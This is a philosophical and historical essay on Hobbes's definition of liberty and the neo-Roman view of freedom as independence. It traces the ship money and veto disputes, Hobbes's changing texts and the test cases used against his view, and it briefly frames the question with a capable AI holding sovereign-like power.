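# Hobbes and the neo-Roman writers on whether subjects of an absolute sovereign are free

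## The question and the people who argued about it

Political writers in seventeenth-century England disagreed about whether a person can be free under a ruler with unlimited power. Such a ruler can take any subject's goods, liberty or life, and answers to no one for it. Yet one subject might live her whole life without the ruler ever interfering with her. She keeps her property, works at the trade she chose, brings up her children as she thinks best and dies in old age. The writers disagreed about whether she was free.

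Nobody at the time put it in exactly that form, but Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679) came close. Chapter 21 of his *Leviathan* lists things subjects are at liberty to do, such as buy and sell, choose their own home, diet and trade, and raise their children as they see fit. The next paragraph adds that none of this abolishes or limits the ruler's power of life and death, which extends even to killing the innocent. Hobbes saw no conflict between these liberties and that power. On his view, liberty as absence of obstacles, a person is free when nothing external stops them doing what they will and are able to do, and nothing stopped this woman. John Milton, James Harrington, Algernon Sidney and others instead held a view of liberty as independence. On their view, a person is free only if they do not live at the will of another, so the woman was a slave even though her ruler was lenient.

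Hobbes and the neo-Roman writers can agree on every fact of a subject's life, including that her ruler leaves her alone but has the power to interfere, and still give opposite answers about whether she is free.

The question has come up again because several companies are trying to build increasingly capable AI, and some people expect the result to be a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person or institution at almost everything. Such a system could have the same kind of power over everyone that the ruler has over this woman, able to do anything to them but mostly leaving them alone.

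### The quarrel over the king's powers

English writers took up the subject because of the way Charles I governed. Charles came to the throne in 1625 believing that his prerogative, the powers a king held in his own right, allowed him to rule without Parliament's consent, as UK Parliament's *The Petition of Right* explains. In 1626 he raised money by a forced loan and imprisoned without trial some of those who refused to pay. Parliament answered in 1628 with the Petition of Right itself, which opens by reciting an old statute against any levy made without the assent of lords, burgesses and other freemen. Charles called no parliament from 1629 to 1640, a period the National Army Museum calls his "personal rule".

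Charles I still needed money, and ship money did more than any other measure to turn a dispute about revenue into one about freedom. It was a medieval levy on ports and coastal towns in time of war. From 1634 Charles collected it in peacetime, and he extended it to inland counties that had never paid it. When John Hampden, a member of Parliament, contested the charge, the king's judges upheld it. Even they did not claim that the king could tax whenever he liked. Robert Berkeley, who sided with the crown, said in his 1638 opinion, printed in *Records of Judicial Cases*, that the people were "subjects, not slaves", and that the only question was whether the king could impose this charge in this special case.

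The lawyer Henry Parker attacked the weak point in that reasoning in *The Case of Shipmoney* (1640), a pamphlet timed for the opening of a new parliament. He accepted that subjects owe the king aid when the country is in danger, but objected to letting the king alone judge whether there is a danger and how much it will cost. His objection applied even to a light tax, because a king who decides these things alone can lay charges "as often and as great as he pleases", and a power meant for emergencies then has no limit. Parker compared people in that position to a villein, an unfree medieval tenant, left to his lord's "absolute discretion".

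Hobbes had written his first political treatise, *The Elements of Law*, a few months earlier, in the spring of 1640. Members of Parliament were then denouncing anyone who preached that "the king may do what he list", and the treatise "did just that", according to The Nation's *The First Counter-revolutionary*. When the new parliament began arresting the king's supporters in November, Hobbes fled to Paris and stayed there eleven years.

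In 1642 the argument moved from taxes to the royal veto. The historian Quentin Skinner traces this change in a chapter of van Gelderen and Skinner's *Republicanism* (2002). A rebellion had broken out in Ireland in October 1641, and in January Charles tried to arrest five members of Parliament by force. In February the two Houses sent the king an ordinance giving them control of the militia. When he stalled, they passed it on 5 March without his assent and declared it binding. This set aside the "negative voice", the king's right to refuse a bill, which John Pym, the unofficial leader of the opposition in the Commons, had called beyond dispute only three months before. Charles replied in June that without this right he would be a mere "Duke of Venice", an elected figurehead. Parker's *Observations* of 2 July used the comparison against him, arguing that the Venetians kept their dukes weak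 because they feared bondage, and that a people whose every law depends on one man's consent is already in bondage.

A veto can go unused for years, which makes Parker's second pamphlet look like an early statement of the case about the woman left alone. But a reviewer of Skinner in The New York Review of Books (2009) points out that Charles's subjects "had the practice of coercion directly before their eyes". They were complaining about taxes they had paid and prisons they had seen, and had little reason to separate the harm of holding a power from the harm of using it.

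Fighting began later in 1642. Parliament won, the army purged the House of Commons of members who opposed it, and the king was executed on 30 January 1649. *An Act for the abolishing the Kingly Office in England and Ireland*, of 17 March, declared the office "unnecessary, burthensom and dangerous to the liberty, safety and publique interest of the people". It combines the two complaints that the reviewer separates, asserting that kings had mostly used their power to oppress and that any single person who holds such power "usually and naturally" comes to set his own will above the laws. On 19 May *An Act Declaring and Constituting the People of England* made the country "a Commonwealth and Free-State", with no king and no House of Lords.

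The new state lasted eleven years, and Oliver Cromwell, its leading general, headed it for about five of them. He dissolved the purged parliament in April 1653 and became Lord Protector that December. He refused the crown in 1657 and died in 1658, and his son lost power within a year. According to UK Parliament's chronology, Charles II returned as king in May 1660, which is known as the Restoration.

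### Sovereign, absolute, arbitrary, free

The two sides often used the same words for different things, so a few definitions are needed before the arguments themselves.

In *Leviathan. The Second Part*, Hobbes imagines a crowd of people each agreeing with every other to accept all the acts of one man or one assembly as their own. He calls this authorising. The crowd united in this way is a commonwealth. Whoever acts for it is the *sovereign*, and everyone else is a subject. The sovereign can be an assembly or a king, so in Hobbes's terms the parliament that abolished the monarchy had only moved sovereignty from the king to itself.

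A sovereign is *absolute* when no law, court or other body can limit its power. Hobbes thought that any real sovereign had to be absolute, because anyone who could limit the ruler would have more power than the ruler and so would be the real sovereign. Most of Charles's opponents disagreed. They thought England was a mixed monarchy, in which king, Lords and Commons shared the highest power, and they accused Charles of trying to turn it into an absolute one.

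*Arbitrary* power is power its holder can use at will, without a check that those subject to it could invoke. The word here describes how someone holds power rather than how they use it, so a kind and predictable ruler may hold arbitrary power, even though in modern English the word suggests caprice or cruelty. Hobbes's sovereign answers to God for breaking the law of nature, but the sovereign's power is still arbitrary because no subject can bring the case. Power can also be arbitrary without being absolute. A slave-owner who can be taken to the king's courts for not paying his debts is not an absolute sovereign, but his power over his slaves may be wholly arbitrary. *Unused power* is power that its holder could exercise at any time but does not. The woman in the opening case lives under power that is absolute, arbitrary and, in her case, unused.

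For Hobbes, *commonwealth* meant any state with a sovereign, including a monarchy. After 1649 the word also meant the English state without a king. A *free state* is a commonwealth whose laws are made by its own citizens and not by a master, domestic or foreign. The phrase translates the Latin *civitas libera*, Cicero's name for Rome before Julius Caesar. England in 1649 may not have met this description, since the "Representatives of the People" named in the Act were the members whom the army had allowed to keep their seats.

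### Who was answering whom

The main works appeared over about forty years, and the order matters for working out who could have been replying to whom.

| Year | Work | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| 1640 | Hobbes, *The Elements of Law* | Circulates in manuscript as Charles recalls Parliament; in print from 1650 |
| 1642 | Hobbes, *De Cive* ("On the Citizen") | Printed in Paris; enlarged edition in 1647 |
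| 1642 | Parker, *Observations upon some of his Majesties late Answers and Expresses* | The veto dispute, shortly before the fighting |
| 1649 | Milton, *The Tenure of Kings and Magistrates* | Defends putting a king on trial |
| 1650 | Marchamont Nedham, *The Case of the Commonwealth of England, Stated* | Urges obedience to the new government |
| 1651 | Hobbes, *Leviathan* | Hobbes returns to England the following winter |
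| 1656 | Nedham, *The Excellencie of a Free-State* | Cromwell's Protectorate |
| 1656 | Harrington, *The Commonwealth of Oceana* | Cromwell's Protectorate |
| 1660 | Milton, *The Readie and Easie Way to Establish a Free Commonwealth* | The last weeks before the Restoration |
| c. 1680–83 | Sidney, *Discourses Concerning Government* | Reign of Charles II; in print only from 1698 |

Skinner chose the name "neo-Roman" in the 1990s for early modern authors who took their idea of liberty from Roman law and history. Their main source was the rule in the *Digest*, a compilation of Roman law, that everyone is either free or a slave, and that a slave is someone under another's power. None of Hobbes's opponents called themselves neo-Roman. The alternative label, "republican", fits badly, because many people who talked this way in the 1640s wanted to restrain the king and did not consider abolishing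 the monarchy. The writers in the table did not form a party. Parker served Parliament as a secretary, and Nedham was a journalist who wrote for both sides in turn. Sidney sat in the Commonwealth's parliament and called Cromwell a tyrant.

Hobbes hardly ever named an English opponent. Ellen Meiksins Wood, reviewing Skinner in the London Review of Books, reports Skinner's view that all three of Hobbes's treatises were aimed directly at parliamentary and radical writers, and finds it hard to deny that Hobbes was responding to the disputes of his time. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books replies that one can rarely even guess which pamphlets Hobbes had read. In *Leviathan* he does attack the ancient sources, blaming Aristotle, Cicero and the schoolmasters who taught them for the belief that "all that lived under Monarchy were slaves". So he knew the claim and thought it dangerous, wherever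 he had learned it.

The neo-Roman writers' replies to Hobbes are just as patchy. Parker wrote his *Observations* nine years before *Leviathan*, so he could not have been answering it. Milton's two tracts argue against the king's defenders and the people who wanted a king back. Nedham added extracts from Hobbes to a second edition of his 1650 book because they supported obedience to whichever government was in control. Of the four, only Harrington answered Hobbes by name on this question, in *Oceana*, where he responded to a remark in *Leviathan* about the Italian city of Lucca.

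Sidney wrote against Sir Robert Filmer, whose defence of absolute monarchy, *Patriarcha*, came out in 1680, long after Filmer wrote it. West (1996), in *Sidney, Filmer & Locke on Monarchical Power*, describes Sidney's *Discourses* as a nearly complete chapter-by-chapter refutation. Officers seized the unpublished manuscript when they arrested Sidney in June 1683 on suspicion of plotting against Charles II. The law of treason required two witnesses, but the prosecution had only one. According to the introduction to Sidney's *A Response to Filmer*, a selection from the book, the presiding judge let the manuscript stand as the second, ruling that "to write is to act". Sidney was beheaded later that year, in part for writing it.

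Filmer and Hobbes both defended absolute rule, but on different grounds, so an argument that works against one may fail against the other. Filmer held that kings inherit their authority from Adam, as fathers of their peoples, and that nobody ever chose them. Sidney, in *Discourses concerning Government*, answers that one man can become master of many only by consent or by force. If the people consented, that settles the dispute, because people who create a government may limit it as they please. This is a strong reply to Filmer, but Hobbes had tried to block it thirty years earlier. In *Leviathan* the subjects consent by making an agreement with one another and not with the sovereign, who has therefore promised them nothing and has no terms to break. Sidney also argues that liberty consists in "an independency upon the will of another". This argument does not depend on how the ruler came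 to power, so it applies to Hobbes's sovereign as much as to Filmer's.

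## Hobbes's definition of liberty

Sidney's argument succeeds against Hobbes only if Sidney's definition of liberty is correct, and Hobbes had already published a different one. If Hobbes's definition is correct, living at a ruler's will does not affect whether a person is free, and the neo-Roman argument fails because its first premise is false.

Hobbes defines liberty at the start of chapter 21 of *Leviathan*, *Of the Liberty of Subjects*, as "the absence of Opposition", by which he means "externall Impediments of motion". He presented this as the ordinary meaning of the word. Many of his readers disagreed, and some thought he habitually redefined words. In *Liberty and Leviathan*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2005) quotes the mathematician John Wallis, who complained that if you speak of chalk, Hobbes will tell you that by chalk he means cheese, and then claim victory when what you said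 is not true of cheese.

### Motion, obstacles and power

The word "motion" comes from Hobbes's general view of nature, in which only bodies and their movements exist. He wanted an account of liberty that would apply to any body. Water between banks is not at liberty to spread, and a prisoner is not at liberty to walk away, because in both cases something outside them stops a movement they would otherwise make. Hobbes meant the comparison literally. He thought people misused the word "free" when they applied it to anything but a body. A free path is one where walkers meet no obstacle, and "free will" can only mean that a person finds nothing to stop him from doing what he wills.

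Hobbes did not keep to this rule. In the same paragraph he says that a gift is free when no law or covenant bound the giver to make it, and that a man speaks freely when no law obliged him to speak otherwise. A law or covenant does not physically block anyone, so these examples use a second sense of liberty, freedom from obligation. Hobbes's interpreters disagree about how much of his politics depends on this second sense.

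Hobbes uses the word "external" to distinguish liberty from power. When a stone lies still, or sickness keeps a man in bed, nothing outside them prevents them from moving. Hobbes says that they lack the power to move, and that the question of liberty does not come up. In a paper on free will, reprinted in *The English works of Thomas Hobbes of Malmesbury, Volume 04*, he contrasts a man in ropes, who lacks the liberty to walk because the impediment is in the ropes, with a lame man, who lacks only the power because the impediment is in himself.

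This fits ordinary speech fairly well, since few people would say that they are unfree to jump over a house. But Hobbes separates a loss of liberty from a loss of power by where the obstacle is, regardless of who put it there, and this has odd results. A kidnapper who locks a man in a room takes away his liberty, but one who leaves the door open and breaks the man's legs takes away only his power. Hobbes could answer that breaking the man's legs is the worse injury, and that calling it a loss of power doesn't excuse it. That is true, but most people would still say that both victims are captives.

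Hobbes then defines a free man as someone who, in the things his strength and wit enable him to do, "is not hindred to doe what he has a will to". So a person can be free or unfree to do something only if he is able to do it and wills it. Pettit thinks readers have missed how much the requirement about the will excludes. On his reading, an obstacle takes away liberty only if it blocks something the person has decided to do.

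### Fear and necessity

Hobbes held that a person who acts from fear acts freely. If a man throws his goods overboard in a storm because he is afraid the ship will sink, Hobbes says that he does it very willingly and could refuse if he chose, so the action is free. A man who pays a debt only because he is afraid of prison also acts freely, since nobody was stopping him from keeping the money.

The argument depends on Hobbes's account of the will. He thought that appetites and fears succeed one another when a person deliberates, and that the will is whichever comes last before the action. A decision made from fear is therefore as much a person's will as one made from greed or love, and the person is free if nothing outside him prevents him from acting on it.

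Hobbes also needed acts done from fear to count as free, because his theory of government begins with frightened people agreeing to obey. If promises made from fear of death did not count, he wrote in *The Elements of Law*, no peace between enemies would hold, and neither would any law. His need for this conclusion is a reason to examine the argument closely, but it does not make the argument wrong. The man who throws his goods overboard in a storm does have a choice, and if he had thrown a passenger overboard to lighten the ship, most people would hold him responsible.

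In his paper on free will, Hobbes says that fear compels a man when it makes him willing to do something, as when he submits to an enemy to avoid being killed. But Hobbes thinks a compelled man still chooses. Even a man whom officers are taking to prison can decide whether to walk or make them drag him.

Hobbes also thought that an action can be both free and necessary. Water running down a channel is at liberty to run, though it cannot do anything else. He thought human action is similar. Every act of will has a cause, which has its own cause, in a chain that goes back to God. Anyone who could see the whole chain would see that each voluntary action had to happen. The person is still free, because liberty requires only that he does what he wills and nothing stops him. Philosophers now call this position compatibilism.

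*Of Liberty and Necessity* came out of a quarrel over free will with John Bramhall, the Anglican bishop of Derry, who thought that a choice cannot be free if earlier causes have settled it. The two men debated the question in 1645 for the Marquess of Newcastle, a patron of Hobbes, and were still publishing against each other more than ten years later. Hobbes tried to prove that everything happens necessarily. He argued that a sufficient cause lacks nothing needed to produce its effect. If the cause could be present without the effect following, something needed was lacking. So a sufficient cause cannot fail to produce its effect, and since everything that happens had a sufficient cause, everything that happens had to happen. Someone who believes in chance, or in choices that nothing determines, will deny that everything has a sufficient cause in this strict sense, and Hobbes gives them little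 reason to accept it. His definition of liberty does not need the proof, however, because it concerns only whether anything stops a person from doing what he wills, not how he came to will it.

### From *The Elements of Law* to *Leviathan*

Hobbes had not always defined liberty this way. In *The Elements of Law* he gives no general definition. He compares people who set up a commonwealth by agreement with servants whom a conqueror has forced to submit, and concludes that both are subject to the same absolute power. The only difference is that the freeman, having submitted voluntarily, expects better treatment and can hope for "employments of honour" that a servant will not get. Liberty in a commonwealth is just this "state of better hope". Hobbes adds that the Latin word for children, *liberi*, also means free people, although a Roman father could kill his son without asking anyone's permission.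 In every other sense, he says, "liberty is the state of him that is not subject".

With that last remark, Hobbes agrees with his neo-Roman opponents that nobody under an absolute sovereign is free. In 1640 he could still deny that the loss of liberty mattered, or that another form of government would avoid it. In the next chapter he calls the loss a grievance in appearance only. He argues that people "would not live together in peace an hour" if everyone could follow his own conscience, and that a man who demands liberty for himself while the rest stay bound is really asking to govern them.

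In *De Cive*, two years later, Hobbes withdraws the concession. He claims that no earlier writer has explained what liberty and servitude are, and he defines liberty as the absence of hindrances to motion. It comes in degrees, so a man in a large prison has more of it than a man in a small one. Some hindrances are external and stop a person absolutely, like the hedges and walls that keep a traveller from trampling the vines beside the road. Others stop a person only through his own choice. A man on a ship, for example, can throw himself into the sea if he wills it, and he stays on board only because he does not. As far as external hindrances go, every subject or servant who is not in chains or in prison is free.

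Hobbes calls hindrances of the second kind *arbitraria*, and scholars disagree about what he meant. Patricia Springborg (2009), in *Liberty Exposed*, a review of Skinner, points out that the Latin word refers to a decision or choice and doesn't suggest unaccountable power, as the modern word "arbitrary" does. She accuses Skinner of reading the modern meaning into it. Pettit suggests that Hobbes was thinking of obligations, which people also bring on themselves by choosing to make agreements, but he admits that this fits badly with the rest of what Hobbes says. Whatever the right reading, this second kind of hindrance made trouble for Hobbes. If something in a person's will can hinder him, then fear of a ruler might hinder him too, and a subject who is never physically restrained might still be less than free.

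In *Leviathan* only external impediments count. Fear is inside the person who feels it, so it cannot take away any liberty.

### Why Hobbes changed his definition

Skinner thinks that Hobbes made these changes to defeat the neo-Roman writers. His *La teoría evolutiva de la libertad de Thomas Hobbes* argues that Hobbes developed the new concept during a heated dispute with people who said that there was no liberty outside free states. His later book, *Hobbes and Republican Liberty* (2008), follows the changes through all three works. Wood, in the London Review of Books, reports that Skinner regards the addition of "external" as "a moment of great historical significance". It made Hobbes the first to answer these writers with his own definition, on which freedom is the absence of impediments and dependence is irrelevant.

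Skinner's explanation makes good sense of why the word "external" could matter so much. Someone who depends on a powerful man's goodwill tends to keep her opinions to herself and avoid projects he might dislike, even if he has never threatened her. If her caution counts as an impediment, his power can reduce her liberty even when he does nothing, but a definition that counts only external impediments rules this out.

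The dates fit this explanation poorly, though. The paper against Bramhall already defines liberty as the absence of impediments outside "the nature and intrinsical quality of the agent", and contrasts the man in ropes with the lame man. According to the notes to Bramhall's *The works of the Most Reverend Father in God*, Bramhall wrote his reply in 1646, although neither piece was printed until the 1650s. So Hobbes had the distinction at least five years before *Leviathan*, and he first used it against a royalist bishop in an argument about God and causation. He may have seen its political use only later, or he may have had both uses in mind from the start.

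Pettit, responding to Skinner's earlier essays, sees no significant change in Hobbes's theory. He thinks Hobbes worked with two kinds of freedom throughout. One is the freedom to choose, which a person gives up by making a binding promise. The other is the freedom to carry out a choice, which a wall or a chain takes away. Both already appear in *The Elements of Law*, where a master has the same power over a servant in chains as over one who is unchained but has covenanted to obey. Pettit thinks the change was mostly in vocabulary. By 1651 Hobbes had become more hostile to classical authors and less willing to accept their use of the word "free".

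Bernard Gert, who reviewed Skinner's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, agrees that Hobbes's definition changed but doubts that this altered his political theory. He thinks Skinner concentrated on the wrong kind of liberty. Hobbes says he will discuss the liberty of subjects only in relation to civil laws, which he calls "artificial chains", so he is talking there about freedom from obligation, not from physical restraint. The text supports Gert's reading. But Hobbes does use the bodily definition politically at least once in chapter 21. He says that if liberty means freedom from chains and prison, it is absurd for people to clamour for it, because they plainly have it already. He seems to be using the definition of liberty to silence a political complaint.

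Others question whether Skinner has correctly identified Hobbes's target. Wood accepts that Hobbes's ideas changed but thinks Hobbes was at least as worried about crowds in the London streets as about any theory of liberty. *Democratical Gentlemen and the Lust for Mastery* argues that Hobbes was attacking a Roman-sounding language of liberty that ambitious men abused, rather than Roman liberty itself. In practice, this view is hard to distinguish from Skinner's, because Hobbes's attack on the ancient authors is also an attack on their readers. There is strong evidence for Skinner's claim that Hobbes wanted to discredit the idea that subjects of a monarch are slaves, but weaker evidence that Hobbes added the word "external" for that purpose.

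### The robber, the locked room and the drug

Hobbes's definition may be right even if he chose it for political reasons, so it needs testing on cases. Suppose a robber points a pistol at a traveller and demands his purse, and the traveller hands it over. On Hobbes's definition the traveller acts freely, like the man in the storm, because he could have refused.

Most people would say that the traveller had no real choice. Hobbes can reply that he calls such a person "compelled", and that the robber plainly wronged the traveller whether or not he made him unfree. Hobbes can also ask critics how the robber differs from the storm, since both leave the victim to choose between his property and his life. A neo-Roman writer would answer that the robber is a person imposing his will and the storm is not. Hobbes's definition cannot capture that difference, but anyone who says it should is assuming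 the neo-Roman view.

A better objection, in Hobbes's own terms, is that the traveller wants to keep both his purse and his life, and the robber is an external body who will prevent him from doing so. Hobbes can answer this only with his account of the will. By the time the traveller acts, his last appetite, which Hobbes calls his will, is to hand over the purse, and nothing hinders him from doing that. The wish to keep both was never his will, so the robber did not reduce his liberty by frustrating it. This reply is consistent, but it makes the definition depend heavily on the idea that people lose no liberty when they are prevented from doing something they have not decided to do.

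A woman is reading in a room when someone quietly locks the door. She stays all evening and never tries the handle. Was she free to leave? Bramhall put a similar case to Hobbes, about a man who does not know that the door of the tennis court is shut. Hobbes answered that it is "no impediment to him that the door is shut" until he has decided to play. Pettit concludes that for Hobbes a person who has not decided to play is neither free nor unfree to play. The woman therefore lost no freedom when the door was locked. By the same reasoning, a jailer could stop his prisoners from being unfree by persuading them not to want to leave.

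Hobbes also says things that suggest the opposite. He begins chapter 21 by saying that whatever cannot move beyond a certain space lacks the liberty to go further, without requiring that it be trying to. In *De Cive* he says that a man in a larger prison has more liberty, which makes sense only if places the man never walks to can count towards his liberty. Yet in the paper against Bramhall Hobbes denies that liberty has degrees, since a man who can do what he will "hath all liberty possible". These statements are inconsistent, which counts against Hobbes.

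Hobbes would do better to give up the tennis-court answer and say that the locked door makes the woman unfree to leave, whether or not she wants to. This is closer to what most people mean by being locked in. But it counts obstacles that a person never meets, so a neo-Roman writer will ask why a door that would stop her if she tried to leave makes her unfree, when a master who could stop her if he chose does not. Hobbes can reply that the door is already locked and will stop her without any further decision, while nothing is in her way until the master decides to stop her, which he may never do.

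In the last case the door is open, but someone has slipped a man a drug that makes him want to stay in the room, and he stays. The drug leaves his strength and intelligence untouched. By Hobbes's definition he is free, because he is able to walk out, nothing outside him prevents it, and he is doing what he wills. It makes no difference that the want came from outside him, because Hobbes thought every want does. He held that when a man first wills something, the cause is always "something else not in his own disposing", and that praise, blame, reward and punishment form everyone's choices in this way.

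This case is the most damaging of the three. Whoever gave the man the drug has kept him there as a lock would, with less risk of escape, yet by Hobbes's definition the man has lost no liberty. Treating the drug as a sickness that removes power would not help Hobbes, because the man still has the power to leave and simply does not want to. Hobbes's stronger reply is to accept the result and point out that parents, teachers and preachers also give people wants they did not ask for. A critic who says the drug makes a man unfree has to explain why an upbringing does not.

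The distinction between causes that take away freedom and causes that don't is hard to draw, but it can still be real. Gert points out in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews that many philosophers now agree with Hobbes that there is no separate faculty of willing, but still think that some appetites are symptoms of mental disorder and that people who act on them do not act voluntarily. So someone can accept that every want has a cause and still hold that some causes take freedom away. Hobbes cannot say this without changing his definition, because it covers only obstacles between the will and the action, and a drug that causes a want acts before there is a will to obstruct.

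## Hobbes on how free a subject is under an absolute sovereign

By Hobbes's definition, every subject who is not in chains or prison has liberty of the body. But people who asked whether a king's subjects were free also wanted to know how much liberty the law left those subjects. Hobbes takes up this question in *Of the Liberty of Subjects*, after defining liberty. His argument has five steps.

1. Laws are artificial chains. People who set up a commonwealth fasten one end of them to the sovereign's lips and the other end to their own ears. These chains hold because breaking them is dangerous, not because it is difficult.
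2. No sovereign can make rules for everything its subjects do and say.
3. Where the sovereign has made no rule, subjects may do whatever they think best for themselves.
4. This liberty does not abolish or limit the sovereign's power of life and death.
5. So a sovereign with unlimited power who makes few rules leaves its subjects with a great deal of liberty.

Hobbes says that a subject's liberties mostly depend on "the silence of the Law", and that they are larger in some times and places than in others, as the sovereign thinks convenient. For example, Englishmen could once use force to recover land wrongfully taken from them, until a statute forbade it. Some countries let a man have several wives and others do not. Hobbes never puts it in quite these words, but on this view the extent of a subject's liberty depends on how much the sovereign commands, not on how much it could command.

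"Liberty" here means freedom from obligation, not from physical restraint, and in that sense the argument is coherent. If a sovereign could forbid a woman's trade tomorrow but has not yet done so, she has no obligation to give it up today. Pettit credits Hobbes with persuading later writers that a power to interfere reduces freedom only when someone exercises it.

The claim that no sovereign can regulate everything was surely true of any seventeenth-century king, but it implies only that subjects will have some liberty, not how much or which liberties. It does not protect the liberty to choose a trade, for example. If a ruler could make and enforce a rule for every action, subjects would have only the liberty that the ruler chose to leave them.

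Hobbes did not think this a reason to want fewer laws. In his chapter *Of Civill Lawes* he writes that law came into the world only to limit natural liberty, so that people would help rather than harm one another. He thought people who demand exemption from the laws are asking for a condition in which everyone else is exempt too, and "all other men may be masters of their lives". So he agreed with his opponents that it is bad to live at the mercy of others, but he thought only an absolute sovereign could prevent it.

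Hobbes also recognises that a power can exist while nobody uses it. In *De Cive*, he compares a sovereign assembly between its meetings to a sleeping king, since both keep their power while giving no commands. In *Leviathan*, he goes further and argues that an unused power can make someone free. The sovereign is not subject to the civil laws, he says, because he can repeal any law that troubles him, and "he is free, that can be free when he will". A king is therefore free of an inconvenient law even while he leaves it in force.

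A critic could use this maxim against Hobbes. If the king is free now because he could repeal the law, then a subject whose liberty lasts only while the king wills it seems less than free now. Hobbes can answer that the maxim is about obligation. Nobody can be obliged to himself alone, because he could release himself whenever he liked, and a law that nobody has made does not oblige anyone either. This answer is consistent, but because Hobbes counts the king as free on the basis of a power the king has not used, Hobbes cannot simply dismiss the idea that such a power also affects the subjects' freedom.

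### Why the sovereign cannot wrong a subject

Hobbes still has to explain how a subject can have liberties that the sovereign may override by killing him. He relies on authorisation, the agreement by which subjects accept all the sovereign's acts as their own. In *Leviathan*, each person also gives up the right of governing himself, on condition that everyone else does the same.

From this he concludes that nothing the sovereign does can be an injury to a subject. In *De Cive*, "injury" means breach of contract, and the sovereign has made no contract with the subjects. In *Leviathan* Hobbes relies on a stronger claim, that every subject is the author of whatever the sovereign does. A subject who complains of what the sovereign did to him is therefore complaining of something he is himself responsible for, and no one can injure himself.

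Hobbes applies this to the biblical story of Uriah, a soldier whom King David sent to his death in battle after sleeping with his wife. Hobbes agrees that David did wrong, because the killing was against equity and so against the law of nature, which binds David as a subject of God. But he says the injury was to God and not to Uriah, because Uriah himself had given David the right to do as he pleased. He cites David's words of repentance as evidence: "To thee only have I sinned."

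Hobbes gives a second example from Athens, where the citizens could vote to banish a man for ten years without accusing him of any crime. They once banished Aristides because of his reputation for justice, and they also banished Hyperbolus, a foul-mouthed jester. Hobbes insists that the people had the right to banish both men, and that an Athenian had the liberty to jest or to be just.

For Hobbes, having the liberty to do something does not protect a person from being killed for it. The woman who lives undisturbed under an absolute ruler is at liberty to weave because no law forbids weaving. If the ruler has her killed for weaving, he may have sinned, but she was still at liberty to weave and he has done her no injury.

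A subject has protection against her neighbours. The sovereign's rules about property determine which goods each subject may enjoy without interference from other subjects, but give no one a right against the sovereign. She may even sue the sovereign over a debt, a piece of land or a fine, provided that he is claiming it under an existing law. Hobbes thinks this is safe to allow because a sovereign who appeals to a law is claiming only what that law gives him. If he takes her land simply by virtue of his power, she has no case, because she authorised him and is therefore the author of the seizure.

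Authorisation is the least convincing part of the theory. In *A Survey of Mr Hobbes His Leviathan*, Edward Hyde, Earl of Clarendon, is willing to swear that Uriah never knew he had given David the right to kill him. Clarendon also argues that even if a nation had made such a reckless grant, it would not bind the descendants of those who made it. Hobbes has an answer in *A Review, and Conclusion*, the last chapter of *Leviathan*, where he says that a person who lives openly under a government's protection counts as having submitted to it, even without an express promise. But living under a government is weak evidence of consent when a person has nowhere else to go, and it is even weaker evidence that she consented to everything the government might ever do.

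John Locke objects to the content of the bargain in *Of Slavery*, a chapter of his *Second Treatise of Government*, arguing that nobody can give away by agreement a power he does not have, and that nobody has power over his own life. Hobbes could reply that his subjects accept some risk of death from one ruler to escape a greater risk from everybody else, and do not transfer a right to destroy themselves. That would explain why a sensible person might agree to live under such a ruler, but it would not make Uriah the author of his own killing.

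However, Hobbes's claim about how much liberty subjects have does not depend on authorisation. If Uriah authorised nothing, David wronged him, but before David gave the order, Uriah was still free to act as he chose wherever the law set no rule.

### What no covenant can give away

Subjects keep some liberties even against a direct command, so these liberties do not depend on the law's silence. Hobbes calls them "the true Liberty of a Subject", meaning the things a subject can refuse to do without injustice. He derives them from the purpose of the covenant. People submit to stay alive, so a promise not to defend one's own body is void, and every subject keeps the liberty to defend himself.

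A subject may therefore disobey an order to kill, wound or maim himself, to go without food, air or medicine, or to let someone attack him without resisting. This holds even if a court has justly condemned him. Nor does he have to confess to a crime without an assurance of pardon. Hobbes distinguishes between telling the sovereign "Kill me, or my fellow, if you please", which a subject has done, and promising "I will kill my selfe, or my fellow", which he has not.

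A subject may refuse an order to do something dangerous or dishonourable unless his refusal would defeat the purpose of having a sovereign. In *De Cive*, Hobbes says that a son may refuse the ruler's order to execute his own father, because someone else will do it and his refusal does not weaken the ruler's authority. A man called up as a soldier may send a capable substitute. Hobbes also says that men who run from a battle out of fear behave dishonourably but not unjustly. Fear does not excuse a man who has enlisted or taken the army's pay, and it excuses nobody when the country needs everyone who can bear arms.

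None of this limits the sovereign's power. The sovereign may still kill the son for refusing and the conscript for staying at home. Hobbes's inalienable liberties are permissions to resist, and nobody has a duty to respect them. When a condemned man fights the officer who comes to hang him, Hobbes thinks neither acts unjustly. A neighbour may not come to the man's aid, even if the man is innocent, because the sovereign could not protect anyone if subjects were free to defend one another against it. But people who have already rebelled together, and all expect to die for it, may go on defending one another until the sovereign offers them a pardon.

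Clarendon found these permissions scandalous. He thought they made a murderer more innocent than his executioner, and he suspected Hobbes of writing the passage about rebels to please the men who had beaten the king. His better objection is that Hobbes interprets the covenant by its words when he wants the sovereign's power to be unlimited, but by what its makers intended when he wants to excuse a subject from an order. Clarendon argues that if intention counts, it should also rule out a power to take lives and estates "without any cause or reason", because no one making such a contract would have intended that. Hobbes has to answer that the subjects intend peace, and that only unlimited power can secure it.

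The duty to obey also lasts only as long as the sovereign has the power to protect the subject, because no covenant can take away a person's right to protect himself when no one else can. This limit was a pressing matter in 1651, two years after the king's execution, when many royalists were deciding whether they could honestly submit to the new government. Hobbes says he added his remarks on it because he saw from several recent English books that people did not understand when a conquered man becomes a subject.

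Hobbes answers that an ordinary subject may submit once the enemy controls his means of living. A soldier must wait until his own side has no army in the field or can no longer feed him. Some royalists thought that submitting would help the enemy. Hobbes replies that the enemy gets only part of a man's estate if he submits, but all of it if he refuses.

Clarendon complained that this allowed subjects to desert a king when he most needed them, and that it had persuaded many to accept a usurper. He reports asking Hobbes in Paris why he would publish such a doctrine, and that Hobbes, half joking, ended by saying, "The truth is, I have a mind to go home."

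Under Hobbes's rule, a subject's duty to obey ends when the ruler becomes too weak to protect her. The rule gives her no check on a strong ruler's power, because she can't appeal to it while he is able to protect her, however he treats the people around her.

### The conquered, the servant and the slave

Most governments did not begin with people choosing a sovereign by agreement, and Hobbes extends his theory to those that began by conquest. People who set up a sovereign by agreement do so because they fear one another, while people who submit to a conqueror do so because they fear him. Hobbes thinks that people who act from fear still act freely, so he holds that both promises bind and that both kinds of sovereign have the same rights. In his view, a king who rules one nation by agreement and another by conquest misunderstands sovereignty if he demands more from the conquered one.

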